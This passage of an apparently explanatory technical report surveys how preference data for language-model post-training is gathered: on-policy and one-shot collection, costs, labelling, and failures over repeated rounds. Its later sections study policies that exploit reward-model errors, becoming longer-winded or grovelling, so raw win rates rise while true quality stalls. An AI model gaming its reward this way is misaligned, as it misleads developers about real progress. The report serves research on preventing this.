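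T-Tech tested whether its reward model could tell good responses from bad. A model wrote eight responses to each prompt in a Russian version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The best responses had a win rate of 92.7 per cent and the worst 70.5 per cent, a gap of 22.2 points. With four other public reward models, the gap was between 1 and 15 points. T-Tech had trained its reward model on contests between models of similar size to teach it fine distinctions, which is good preparation for ranking 16 responses from the same policy.

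T-pro 2.0 itself scored 91.1 on this benchmark in its reasoning mode, compared with 84.0 for the original Qwen 3. But T-Tech had also replaced part of the model's vocabulary, trained it on another 40 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on half a million examples. The developers credit the DPO stage with better alignment, coherence and reasoning structure, but give no scores from before and after it. The report shows that a single large on-policy round is practical for a model of this size, but not how much the round helped.

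### Olmo 3 and delta learning

A year after Tülu 3, the Allen Institute took a different approach with its Olmo 3 models, relying heavily on pairs in which both responses came from outside models. The idea came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if neither is very good. The paper's best dataset of this kind had 264,806 pairs and used no judge, always preferring the response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to the one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. In some pairs the larger model solved a mathematics or coding problem that the smaller one got wrong, and in others it gave a more detailed answer.

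For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers made 200,000 pairs from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 (chosen) and the 0.6-billion-parameter one (rejected). *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two ways of using these responses to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average of ten tests | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
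| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen responses made it worse on every test, while DPO improved the average by 2.6 points using the same responses. The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO suggests how this can happen. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the chosen responses, whereas DPO multiplies the model's existing probabilities by the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies. If the 32-billion-parameter model checks its working and the 0.6-billion-parameter one doesn't, DPO makes checking more likely without requiring the student to copy everything else the larger model does.

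This is a counterexample to the view that preference tuning needs on-policy data. But the table compares DPO with imitation and has no row for pairs sampled from Olmo 3 itself, so it doesn't show whether those pairs would have worked better or worse.

After DPO, Olmo 3's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which also supplied plenty of fresh samples. Checkers scored mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model judged general chat. On a slightly different starting model, reinforcement learning alone raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These averages come from single evaluation runs, but they suggest that pairs from outside models and fresh samples can complement each other.

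### When the pool of models gets too good

For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, the developers also made preference pairs by having a GPT model judge responses from a pool of models, as they had for Tülu 3. They first upgraded the judge and replaced the older models in the pool with stronger ones. These changes brought no gains over their earlier preference data and sometimes made results worse.

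The developers suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. They therefore included responses from weaker models in each set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. They found these changes critical to the quality of the data.

On-policy collection can run into the same difficulty, because a better policy also writes more responses of similar quality. T-Tech drew more samples and used the best and worst, while the Olmo 3 developers added responses from a much weaker model. The weaker model provides contrast with little compute, but it may have faults that the policy doesn't. In the email example, a policy that always proposes a new date has little to learn from a rejected response that leaves one out.

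### Style as a shortcut

Using the same two models for every pair has another weakness. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the two models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent. Someone who looks only at the bullet points, and guesses when they don't help, would identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

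½ + ½ × |p_chosen − p_rejected|,

where the two p's are the rates at which the models use bullet points. Here that is 75 per cent. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the student to write bullet points. More data doesn't help, because every new pair has the same bias. With a varied pool of models and a judge that looks only at quality, the model that likes bullet points would sometimes win and sometimes lose, so the shortcut would be less reliable.

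Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which many models had written the responses and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the average benchmark score of each of the other six models they trained. Pairs from two sizes of Qwen 3 made half of those models worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved far less. For the OLMo 2 model, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the pairs from two models lowered it by an average of 0.1 points.

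The replacement removed both the judge and the variety of models. Curci and colleagues partly separated the two effects by adding more models without a judge. This recovered some of the loss for most of the models they trained, so variety seems to matter on its own.

These results are hard to reconcile with the gains in Olmo 3, whose reasoning version learned from a single pair of models. The experiments by Curci and colleagues used older models with at most 8 billion parameters and no long reasoning. In Olmo 3, the difference in reasoning ability between the two Qwen models may have been large enough to outweigh their differences in style. The Olmo 3 developers had noticed that the larger model wrote longer responses. For the version without long reasoning, they limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in chat data and added judged pairs from other models.

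The formula also suggests that on-policy pairs would remove the bias from using two different writers. If both responses come from the same policy, they are equally likely to contain bullet points before anyone labels them. Style can then predict the label only if the labeller prefers a style or if that style tends to go with better answers. A labeller's bias towards long or neatly formatted responses would remain.

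### Feedback from product users

Companies with many users can learn from what people do with a model's responses, without paying anyone to compare them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described doing this in September 2025. Its Tab model, which was handling more than 400 million requests a day, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor released a version of the model, collected users' reactions, updated the model and repeated the process. Releasing a version and gathering enough data for the next update took one and a half to two hours, compared with the weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta.

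Accepting or rejecting a suggestion doesn't create a preference pair, because the user sees only one response. Cursor used reinforcement learning with a reward for each outcome. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

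Cursor's Tab model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor chose this training so that the model itself would learn to avoid bad suggestions, without a separate model to filter them. The method needs samples from the current model, so Cursor had to release each new version and collect users' reactions quickly.

Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Both changes are relative, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which the reward was designed to achieve.

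The feedback comes from real work, but it is less specific than a labeller's comparison of two responses to the same prompt under the same conditions. Users may reject a good suggestion because their plans have changed, or accept a flawed one and find the mistake later. Cursor's account is evidence that a company can refresh on-policy data several times a day at a very large scale, but it doesn't show that preference pairs would benefit from the same pace.

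### What developers disclose

Most developers of leading models do not publish their preference pairs, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. Outsiders therefore can't check where the responses came from, how old they were or how reliable the labels are.

People outside the companies can run such checks only on public data, as Djuhera and colleagues did with five open datasets. They scored the pairs with the reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained. Its scores matched only 70 to 80 per cent of the labels in four of the datasets, including the Tülu 3 data. Some of the mismatches are probably the reward model's own mistakes, since it did poorly on the hard chat examples in RewardBench, but a second reward model led to similar conclusions. The researchers filtered and combined the five datasets into one that was 30 per cent smaller than the Tülu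 3 data and gave better results on key benchmarks.

Much of the public information about the leading models of 2026 is second-hand. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes a change in how developers organise the stages after pretraining. They first fine-tune one model, then train copies of it as specialists in different fields, and finally combine the specialists' skills in a single model through on-policy distillation. In this last stage, the final model generates responses and the specialists act as its teachers by providing the probability they assign to each token.

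On-policy distillation still samples responses from the current model, so training deals with the mistakes that model actually makes. It replaces preference labels with the teachers' probabilities, which provide feedback for every token rather than once per pair of responses. The method depends on a teacher that is better than the student in the relevant field.

According to Lambert, the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced this form of distillation with its MiMo-V2-Flash model, and DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. Developers may still use preference tuning earlier in the process, because they train the specialists with older recipes. Those recipes can include several rounds in which the model writes new responses, a reward model or language model scores them, and DPO or reinforcement learning updates the model.

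Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, sampling from current models has become a large part of training at these companies. The estimate doesn't cover how much of that sampling produces preference pairs, or how often people still label them.

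## Costs in computing, annotation and time

For a small model, the computing for a round of on-policy training costs little compared with human labels. If a reward model labels the responses instead, generating them is usually the main expense.

### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, running a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. This rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text.

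Suppose developers draw n responses of L tokens to each of P prompts, score them all with a reward model of M parameters, and train on one pair per prompt. Ignoring the prompts themselves, the operations are:

- generation: 2N × P × n × L
- scoring: 2M × P × n × L
- training: 8N × P × 2 × L

Training takes 8N per token here because the reference model also has to process both responses.

The table applies these formulas to 60,000 prompts and responses of 500 tokens, with a policy and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each. The figures are in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations):

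| Step | 16 samples per prompt | 2 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Scoring | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Training | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Total | 19.2 | 5.8 |

Generating and scoring 16 samples takes four times as many operations as training, and seven eighths of that work goes into responses the developers discard. Generating and scoring two samples takes half as many operations as training.

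Zhang and colleagues report that online DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, with two samples per prompt, used 19.8 exaFLOPs. Generating every pair but training on only 30 per cent of them used about 10.9 exaFLOPs. The difference implies that generating and scoring took a little over half as much computing as training, which roughly matches the estimate.

Training again on old pairs takes much less compute than running a new round. Developers can save the reference model's probabilities from the first pass, so a second pass over the 60,000 pairs takes only 2.9 exaFLOPs.

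### Why generation is slower than the count suggests

Generation produces a response's tokens one at a time, whereas training can process them all at once because the text already exists. For every new token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating many responses together is faster because one fetch serves them all. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that producing the next token with Llama 3.1 8B took 15.4 milliseconds for a single response and only 24.4 milliseconds for 128 responses together.

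The advantage of generating many responses at once disappears as responses finish. In a batch of 128 responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the speed of each processor fell from 13.71 trillion operations a second to 0.11 trillion near the end. The last response ran alone for 46 to 82 per cent of the generation time, depending on the length limit. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a milder case with Qwen2.5-7B, in which 99 per cent of responses were complete within 30 seconds but the whole batch took 88 seconds.

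*RollPacker* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning on 32 processors, generation took about 70 per cent of the time and training 21 to 23 per cent. Generation needs about 2N operations per token and training about 6N, where N is the number of model parameters. If training used every generated token, generation therefore took about three times as long for a third of the operations, or roughly ten times as long per operation.

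Suppose a processor rents for $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second in training and scoring, but only 40 trillion in generation. The round with 16 samples then takes about 61 processor-hours, 53 of them for generation, and costs about $180. The round with two samples takes about 10 processor-hours and costs $30.

Better scheduling can recover only part of the lost time. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that the processors generating responses were idle for 17 to 57 per cent of the generation period. Assigning responses with their exact lengths known in advance changed the finishing time by at most 0.2 per cent, because generation could not finish until the longest response was complete. Training on slightly older samples did not remove the idle time. In one workload, the idle share rose from 17.1 to 26.5 per cent when samples could be up to two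 updates old.

One system moves unfinished responses between processors and abandons the slowest ones once enough other responses to the same prompt are complete. This cut the time per update by 21 to 22 per cent on long reasoning tasks. For preference pairs, abandoning slow responses could bias the data towards shorter responses.

Most of these measurements come from reinforcement learning, where training waits for the longest response at every update. In a large round of preference collection, this wait happens only once, at the end.

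Generation takes an even larger share of the computing when responses are long. *Olmo 3* describes training reasoning models with reinforcement learning on responses that averaged over 10,000 tokens, at least 20 times as long as in the example. For the 7-billion-parameter model, seven machines generated responses and two did the training, and the training machines still spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data. The paper estimates that generation used 14 times as much computing as training. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose models did not write such long reasoning, used 8 processors for generation and 32 for training.

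Tasks that involve tools can take even longer. In the November 2026 talk, Lambert also showed figures from a Microsoft AI training run in which the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering.

### The cost of trial runs

The final training run is a small part of the computing. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that 97.1 per cent of the computing for DPO in Olmo 3 went on development, including failed runs and trials of different data and settings. That is about 33 times as much as the final runs used. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues* gives a range of 10 to 100 times the final run's computing for developing a post-training recipe.

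Trials take much less compute with fixed pairs, because DPO then runs much like supervised fine-tuning, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out. In the example with 16 samples, generating one set of pairs and using it for 30 trials takes about 131 exaFLOPs, compared with 576 if every trial generates its own pairs.

First-round trials can share preference pairs if they start from the same model. In later rounds, each trial has a different policy, so shared pairs would be off-policy for most of the trials.

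### What labels cost

According to Lambert, a human preference label cost about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a frontier model cost less than one cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives lower prices for a much simpler task, deciding whether a short TikTok comment is hate speech. Preference labels probably cost at least that much, because comparing two responses involves far more reading.

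| Labeller and task | Price per label | Price of 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person comparing responses | $1 to over $10 | $60,000 to over $600,000 |
| Frontier model comparing responses | Under $0.01 | Under $600 |
| Person classifying a short comment | $0.083 | About $5,000 |
| GPT-5.2 classifying a short comment | $0.001 | About $60 |

At $1 each, 60,000 human labels cost more than 300 times as much as the computing for the round with 16 samples. Developers who pay for human labels can therefore afford a lot of extra computing to reduce the number they need, for example by choosing pairs more carefully.

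The price for a frontier model assumes one comparison per prompt. Scoring all 16 responses to every prompt would take 960,000 judgements and cost $9,600 at one cent each. Running the 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same responses would cost about $16 under the earlier assumptions. A reward model is therefore more practical when developers draw many samples, provided that its judgements are good enough.

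Expert labels can cost much more. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume that each high-quality training example costs $100, so 60,000 examples would cost $6 million. Their figure is mainly for difficult problems with verifiable answers, which take longer to prepare than a preference comparison.

They also estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for that year's leading models. But the revenue comes from many kinds of data, while the computing figure covers only the final training runs of a few models. In Olmo 3, final runs accounted for 18 per cent of the computing used in training and development. If the share were the same for the models in their estimate, the total computing would have cost more than the labels.

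### Quality checks

Usable labels cost more than the price per label if developers have to discard some. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Their answers cost $40.98 per 100, but the researchers kept only those from people who passed their quality checks, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable answers. Carefully recruited students cost more per answer ($68.75 per 100) but less per usable answer. If developers paid $1 per preference label and had to discard the same share as the crowdworkers' answers, 60,000 usable labels would cost about $137,000.

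Screening annotators before they start can reduce this waste. OpenAI used about 40 screened contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to the COSI 230B lecture notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 preference pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so each pair costs less than if people compared two responses at a time. But the pairs are not independent, because one misjudged response affects several of them.

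Even good annotators often disagree. The tianpan.co blog post *Preference Data on a Budget* (2026) suggests expecting agreement of 60 to 75 per cent, broadly in line with the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI researchers recorded. Developers can ask several people to label each pair and use the majority label. If each person is right 77 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 87 per cent of the time, at three times the price. The same money would buy single labels for three times as many pairs, which may be more useful for training. Repeated labels are more clearly worthwhile for checking annotators and clarifying ambiguous instructions.

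Lambert describes model labels as less noisy than human labels but more biased. Asking the same model again does little to correct its bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested preferences for markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two people chose the formatted response 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The test had only 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

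Developers can send difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model. If people label a tenth of the 60,000 pairs at $1 each and a model labels the rest at one cent each, the total is $6,540. The saving depends on identifying the difficult pairs, and a biased labelling model may be confident about pairs it gets wrong.

### Waiting for human labels

Two responses of 500 tokens each contain roughly 750 words together. If an annotator needs three minutes to read and compare them, 60,000 comparisons take 3,000 hours, or a week's work for 100 people at 30 hours each. At $20 an hour, the labor costs $1 per label, excluding recruitment, training and checking.

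Setting up the work takes longer than the labelling. Lambert says developers first have to find a supplier and agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. They may need to book annotators with skills in demand, such as mathematics or coding, weeks ahead. A small contract of about $500,000 might then deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Developers use the first batches to refine the instructions, and often discard more of that data than of later batches. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

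Collecting preference data in repeated rounds works only if the developers can use each batch quickly. They need training and evaluation software ready before the first labels arrive so that they can tell the supplier what to change. Otherwise, they may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model they no longer trust, or the data may be out of date by the time they can use it.

Repeated rounds need a standing workforce of annotators. If 100 people label for one week each month, the developers have to give them other work for the rest of the month or risk losing them. Replacements need training and may apply the instructions differently, so a change in the labels between rounds could reflect the new staff rather than the new policy. Suppliers plan staffing weeks or months ahead, so developers can't easily delay a batch if the next model isn't ready.

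Processors may also be idle while people label the samples. With human labels and two samples per prompt, the computing in the example takes about nine processor-hours, or little more than an hour on eight processors. Reserving those eight processors for the week of labelling would cost about $4,000, far more than the computing. Developers can usually use them for other work, so the delay to the project is likely to matter more than the rental cost. Five rounds with a week of labelling each add five weeks, even if the training takes only a few hours.

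### Comparison with one-shot collection

| | One-shot collection | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Once, or not at all with an existing dataset | In every round, and again for most later trials |
| Labels | One purchase, or free with a public dataset | A purchase in every round, though the total number can be the same |
| Delay | One wait for labels | A wait in every round if people do the labelling |
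| Reuse by other models | Easy, especially if the responses come from varied or stronger models | Possible, but the pairs are off-policy for the new model |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can train on exactly the same pairs | Repeating the process also requires each round's policy, sampling settings and labeller |
| Ageing of the data | The responses become less like the policy's during training | New responses stay close to the policy's, while old ones age |

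Other researchers can train on the published final pairs from repeated rounds, but they can't use those pairs to test a change to the first round. That change would produce a different policy, so every later round would need new responses and labels. If the labeller was a commercial model, its owner may also have changed or withdrawn it.

Even one-shot collection may be hard to reproduce when humans provide the labels. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that supplier contracts often restrict the release of the data. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

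### When one-shot collection makes sense

One-shot collection is a sensible first choice when a public dataset contains better responses than the model can write. Developers can check this cheaply with the comparison test by Sun and colleagues. If the dataset's responses are better, paying for fresh ones from the model would probably produce worse training data.

Developers can also make fixed pairs from outside models with little computation. *Olmo 3* used two Qwen 3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and their pairs need no labeller. If all responses are the same length, generating one such pair takes about as many operations as generating and scoring two responses with 8-billion-parameter models, and about an eighth as many as generating and scoring 16. Developers can then reuse the pairs in every trial.

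Fixed pairs are useful for research that compares training methods, because every method can learn from the same data. Collecting pairs only once also suits projects that need to adjust the model only slightly, since the policy has less opportunity to drift from the labelled responses.

Developers who need human labels but can afford only one labelling contract can still use fresh samples. They can train a reward model on the human labels and use it to label new responses in later rounds. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, this approach captured most of the gain from repeated labelling, and in the example it would add only $30 to $180 of computing per round. Checking the reward model against a few hundred new human comparisons would cost much less than buying another 60,000.

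## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

Repeated rounds can spread a labeller's mistakes through the training data. If the labeller overrates some kind of response, training makes such responses more common, so they appear in more of the next round's pairs and win most of them. Whether the next round entrenches or corrects the mistake depends mainly on where the new labels come from.

### How a loop confirms its own mistakes

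Suppose the email example has a fourth response, a grovelling apology three paragraphs long. People rate it no higher than the excuse, so its true reward is 0. But the reward model was trained on pairs in which the more apologetic response was always better, and it scores the grovelling apology at 4, above the new-date reply's 3. The original policy produces the grovelling apology 1 per cent of the time and the excuse 89 per cent.

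One ideal update with β = 1 raises the grovelling apology's share to 29 per cent. About 41 per cent of random pairs now compare it with a different response, up from 2 per cent. If the same reward model labels the pairs using its Bradley-Terry probabilities, the grovelling apology beats the new-date reply 73 per cent of the time, and thousands of extra labels only repeat the original mistake. If people label the pairs, they prefer the new-date reply 95 per cent of the time. Sampling the bad response more often also makes the mistake easier to correct, but only if people supply the new labels.

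The table shows the grovelling apology's share after a second ideal update:

| Labels in the second round | Original model as reference | Previous policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward model | 29% | 84% |
| Accurate new labels | 1% | 9% |

When each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the rewards compound, so an uncorrected mistake comes to dominate the policy. Even accurate labels in later rounds do not completely remove a mistake from the first round, because the new reference still contains it.

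Anthropic and Meta collected new human labels between rounds, while Dong and colleagues kept the same reward model throughout. A model that labels its own responses falls between these approaches, because its judgements change every round but contain no new information from people.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a frozen reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes. They used four small tasks with a known true score, such as fitting as many different nouns as possible into a short text. For each task, they trained a reward model on 50,000 labelled pairs and used it to label fresh samples for DPO. On most tasks, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's latest responses as training went on. At some points it agreed with the true score only about half the time, no better than guessing.

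Their method, D2PO, updates the reward model with a small number of trusted labels:

1. Sample pairs from the current policy, let the reward model label them, and update the policy with DPO.
2. After many of these updates, send a few recent pairs to the trusted labeller, usually the ones to which the reward model gives the most similar scores.
3. Train both the reward model and the policy on the trusted labels, then go back to step 1.

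The reward model never trains on its own labels. Each task used 1,000 to 4,000 new trusted labels and 16,000 to 64,000 labels from the reward model. The reward model's accuracy no longer fell towards chance. In a task that rewarded using certain common words, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to reach a score that took about 300 when the policy learned from trusted labels alone. Both methods had already used 1,600 labelled pairs. D2PO had no clear advantage on arithmetic. Sending random pairs to the trusted labeller generally worked about as well as sending close ones.

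Singhal and colleagues also trained a chat model based on Llama 2 7B, using 500 GPT-4 labels that cost $60. D2PO raised the labeller's scores more than the alternatives did, but the results on AlpacaEval 2 were mixed. With GPT-4 as the trusted labeller, D2PO had a length-corrected win rate of 8.3 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for online DPO without the extra reward-model labels. With Eurus, a public reward model, as the trusted labeller, D2PO scored 6.3 per cent, while online DPO with a frozen reward model scored 10.4 per cent. An up-to-date reward model follows its labeller more closely, which helps only to the extent that the labeller's preferences are right.

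### Four rounds with fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether new labels in every round prevent overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stops improving or falls. The policy was a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges.

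In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy was largely free to exploit the reward model's errors. They repeated each experiment with eight random seeds, except for one setting where they used four.

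After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, even though training was still optimising the policy against its reward model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

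Average scores also did not show all of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full range of scores from the two models, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round. This matters because strong optimisation pushes a policy towards the few responses that its reward model overrates most.

They also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

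| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | All rounds pooled, the latest round only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was clearly best |
| Reward models | The latest model, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The original model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

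Pooling probably did better largely because it gave the fourth reward model about 4,000 pairs, while the other two options gave it 1,000. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, which suggests that variety across rounds matters less than the number of labels. The experiment had no reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the original policy, so it doesn't show how much fresh labels helped.

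Policies that started each round from the latest model overoptimised in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. Falling entropy was part of the cause. Policies that started each round from a blend of the weights at the start and end of the previous round improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

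Dong and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the latest model and reported no loss of performance. They used DPO with a much larger policy and reward model, so their runs may never have overoptimised enough to need restarts. Restarting protects against overoptimisation, but it requires extra training and limits how far a good policy can improve.

Reward models in practice are many times larger than those in this experiment. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which policy size did not change the general shape of overoptimisation, but reward model size clearly mattered in their own results. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, every approach improved, and combining the scores of several reward models performed almost as well as pooling the data. The exact point at which gains faded may therefore not carry over to larger models. The gold model also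 provided both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment couldn't detect any fault that the gold model rewarded.

### Growing length

Growth in response length is the easiest of these faults to measure. If a reward model scores longer responses slightly higher, the chosen responses are longer on average, the next policy produces longer ones, and the next round's pairs start from a greater average length.

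Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked answer length over three rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used responses from an existing dataset, and the next two used fresh samples. After the third round, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 was about 5,600 characters long, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, one model gave six reasons, including lunar eclipses and equinoxes, followed by a summary and a note about pollution and humidity.

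To counter this, they added the difference in length to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β × margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) ).

The margin is the usual DPO one, lengths are in tokens, and α is 0.02 from the second round on. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is +1, so the loss treats the pair as already partly learned and training pushes less hard. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the term is −1 and training pushes harder. A long response can still be the chosen one, but it has less influence on the policy.

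| Model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |
| With the length term, round 3 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

The long-winded model's raw win rate is seven points higher, so developers who track only raw win rates could mistake growing length for progress.

With the length term, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 72.0 to 65.8 per cent over the three rounds. Liu and colleagues don't report the same figure for ordinary iterative DPO, so the cause could be shorter reasoning or more rounds of training on chat. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, both three-round models did worse than a model trained only on the first round's pairs (18.1 and 20.7 per cent, against 22.1). Liu and colleagues also used the latest policy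 as the reference in each round, which probably sped up the growth in length by compounding the reward model's bias.

A length penalty deals only with length. If the reward model also overrates bullet points or confident claims, repeated rounds of training can amplify those too, and developers have to notice each bias before they can correct for it.

### Models that label their own responses

Self-labelling removes the cost of outside labels, and the labeller can improve along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues reported encouraging results for the Llama 2 70B model that scored its own answers out of five:

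| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one self-labelled round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The model became slightly better at judging even though it received no further examples of how to judge. The paper suggests that this came from following instructions better in general. But the test used responses written by people, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at judging its own latest responses, which is what the loop depends on. The answers also more than doubled in length, and the win rates are not corrected for this. The paper predicts that the gains will eventually level off and leaves open whether the policy could learn to exploit its own judgements.

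A policy trained with DPO can also label responses with its implied reward, without being prompted to judge them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DICE, a method that uses this reward to rank 16 samples per prompt, pairs the best with the worst, and runs DPO again.

The uncorrected rewards strongly favoured longer responses. In the first round, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each character, set so that the average difference almost disappeared. With this penalty, a model based on Mistral 7B had a length-corrected win rate of 18.9 per cent after one round, compared with 13.3 per cent without it. Doubling the penalty reduced the win rate to 14.4 per cent because the responses became too short.

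They also mixed in pairs from the dataset behind the original DPO training, to keep the model from drifting from what it had learned there. An equal mix worked best over two rounds. The win rate rose from 12.7 to 19.0 and then 20.7 per cent for the Mistral model, and from 18.2 to 25.1 and then 27.6 per cent for one based on Llama 3 8B. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the researchers saw no further improvement after the third. They chose the KL weight by its results on AlpacaEval 2, so the gains on that benchmark may be slightly too high.

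Swamy and colleagues' explanation for fixed reward models may also explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. The original pairs can teach a model more about judging responses than about writing them. Self-labelling can then narrow that gap, but it stops helping once the policy writes as well as it judges. The two rounds of gains followed by a plateau fit this explanation but don't prove it.

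Other results suggest keeping the labeller separate from the policy. Singhal and colleagues tried using the policy's implied reward to label samples, and it failed on two of the four small tasks and did poorly on a third, though it did best on the last. They suspect that training on its own noisy labels damaged the policy's ability to judge. A separate reward model avoids this if it trains only on trusted labels.

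### Why self-labelling slows down

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four self-labelled rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini score the chosen and rejected responses in the preference pairs. Over the rounds, the average gap between the two scores shrank ninefold, because the rejected responses improved more than the chosen ones.

If the two responses are nearly the same, the weight changes that would make one more likely and the other less likely almost cancel, and the model hardly learns anything. The length-corrected win rate over the four rounds was 13.3, 17.0, 17.5 and 19.9 per cent, which is a slowdown rather than the collapse the paper describes.

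Wang and colleagues restored the contrast in two ways. For the rejected response, they also sampled from the original model and took the worst response from either model. For the chosen response, they first trained a temporary model on these pairs, and used its best response if it beat the current model's. Each of these rounds trains two models, so they compared two rounds with four ordinary ones:

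| Method | Rounds | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-labelling | 4 | 19.9% |
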